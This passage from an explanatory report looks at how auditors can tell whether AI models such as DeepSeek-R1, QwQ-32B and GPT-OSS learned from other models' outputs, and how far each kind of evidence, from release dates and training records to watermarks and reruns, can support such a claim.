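For R1, the reference was a much smaller model from a year earlier. R1 started from the weights of DeepSeek-V3-Base, so its score also reflects what V3 learned in pre-training. Both o1 and QwQ-32B-Preview were available before R1, so release dates don't help us choose between them. The ranking shows only that R1 shares something with other reasoning models that the older DeepSeek model lacked. DeepSeek has released V3-Base, and using it as the reference would isolate the effect of the later training.

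In a second test, Rawat and colleagues checked for signs that a student had learned from o1, which uses unusual Unicode characters far more than most models. They prepared two versions of each o1 response, one with the original characters and one with plain codes in their place. They then measured how much the student's advantage over the reference in predicting the text shrank with the codes. The drop was between 0.057 and 0.073 for four students they had trained on o1's outputs. For nine models that they didn't expect to have learned from o1, the largest drop was 0.037, which still had a p-value of 5 × 10⁻¹¹.

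R1's gap was 0.94, about 13 times the largest gap among the known students. This could be a sign of o1's influence, but a gap so far outside the known range may have another cause, such as the old reference. The gap depends on the choice of reference. For GPT-OSS-120B, it was 0.83 with GPT-2 XL as the reference and 0.32 with GPT-OSS-20B. Rawat and colleagues treat the test as a cue, not as sufficient evidence on its own.

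The GPT-OSS ranking is very weak evidence about which model, if any, taught GPT-OSS directly. GPT-2 XL is too old to be a good reference, and o1 ranked low, possibly because it shows only a summary of its reasoning. OpenAI made both o1 and GPT-OSS, so a common ancestor is at least as plausible as a hop from R1. If R1 and GPT-OSS had both learned from o1, GPT-OSS might predict R1's text well without having trained on it.

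The hidden reasoning of o1 could distort all three rankings, so they aren't independent evidence. One of the researchers works at OpenAI, which helped fund the study and has an interest in its findings about DeepSeek.

### What the developers and US agencies have said

Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI do not appear to have responded publicly to these results. Earlier, when *Nature* published DeepSeek's work on R1 in 2025, the company denied deliberately training on OpenAI's outputs but acknowledged that some web pages in its pre-training data contained answers written by OpenAI's models. If this account is true, R1 could resemble o1 or its relatives without a direct hop.

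In a September 2026 advisory on distillation by Chinese companies, the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek of training R1 and V3 on American models' outputs. The advisory's list of twelve source models doesn't include o1. Two of the listed models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, came out after R1's release in January 2025, so they cannot have helped train the original R1. They could have helped train later versions of R1 or V3, but the advisory doesn't list the sources for each model separately. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are old enough to have helped train the original R1.

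The advisory dates Alibaba's alleged distillation of Claude and GPT-5 to late 2025, months after QwQ-32B came out, so that accusation isn't evidence about whether QwQ-32B learned from R1. News coverage such as Deccan Chronicle's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models* (2026) reports the same accusations, so an auditor shouldn't count it as additional evidence.

### Evidence that separates the paths

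Dates can rule out a path but can't establish one. They rule it out only for the public version of a model, since the developer and its partners may have had earlier access.

Records can establish a path between models, and sometimes rule one out. Olmo 3's developers used a collection of reasoning data from several models, but kept only the DeepSeek and Qwen samples that involved no Llama model. That is good evidence against a path from Llama through this collection, though not through other data. A provider's logs are weaker evidence about training. Anthropic could count the exchanges it attributed to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, but its logs can't show which models, if any, those companies trained on them.

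Records should also identify versions, because two links can exist without forming a chain. If B learned from A in May but C trained on the outputs of B's January version, nothing from A reached C through B. DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025. X-Coder learned partly from the updated version, while s1.1-32B learned from the January version. If Claude 3.7 helped train only the updated version, it could be an ancestor of X-Coder through R1, but not of s1.1-32B. Multiplying the confidences in two links makes sense only if both links involve the same version of the middle model.

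When the records are unclear, an auditor could use reference checkpoints to test which version of B produced C's training text. This would require checkpoints of B from before and after it learned from A, and of C from before and after it learned from B. If C trained on the later B's text, its predictions of that text should have improved more than its predictions of the earlier B's text. No published study appears to have tried this, and it would work only if learning from A had changed B's writing enough to tell the two versions apart.

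Habits unique to one generator can help distinguish a direct path from an indirect one. Suppose model A has two unusual habits and model B learned only one of them. If model C has the other, some of A's text probably reached C without passing through B, either directly, through another teacher or from the web. If C has only the habit that B learned, a path through B is enough to explain it.

Few habits are unique to one model, however. Llama-3.3-70B used step headings marked with two hash signs in all of 200 mathematics responses, but *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* lists step headings with three hash signs among the most typical patterns of Qwen3-235B-A22B. A watermark is safer evidence because nobody without the key would produce it except by chance or by learning from marked text.

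Only a rerun can measure how much of the effect each path carries. If A's outputs reached C both directly and through B, the auditor would rerun the chain with one path cut at a time. The effects of the two cuts may not add up to the total effect, because C may learn the trait fully from either source. Analyzing the finished model cannot yet replace these reruns. Liu and colleagues trace individual sentences to a known teacher but leave it to future work to determine which of several teachers contributed a skill.

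| Evidence | Strongest claim it supports | Commonest mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Release dates | The student could not have learned from this public version | Treating a possible hop as a likely one |
| Training records | This version's outputs were in the training data | Assuming that an unlisted model played no part |
| Provider's logs | This company collected the outputs | Assuming that a particular model trained on them |
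| Similar outputs | The student resembles this candidate more than the others in the pool | Naming it as the teacher when the real one may be missing |
| Reference checkpoints | The resemblance grew between these two checkpoints | Crediting one teacher with everything that changed |
| Watermark or other unique mark | This generator's text influenced the student by some path | Assuming that the path was direct |
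| Rerun of the chain | Changing the origin changed the trait by this much in this chain | Expecting the same effect in a different chain |
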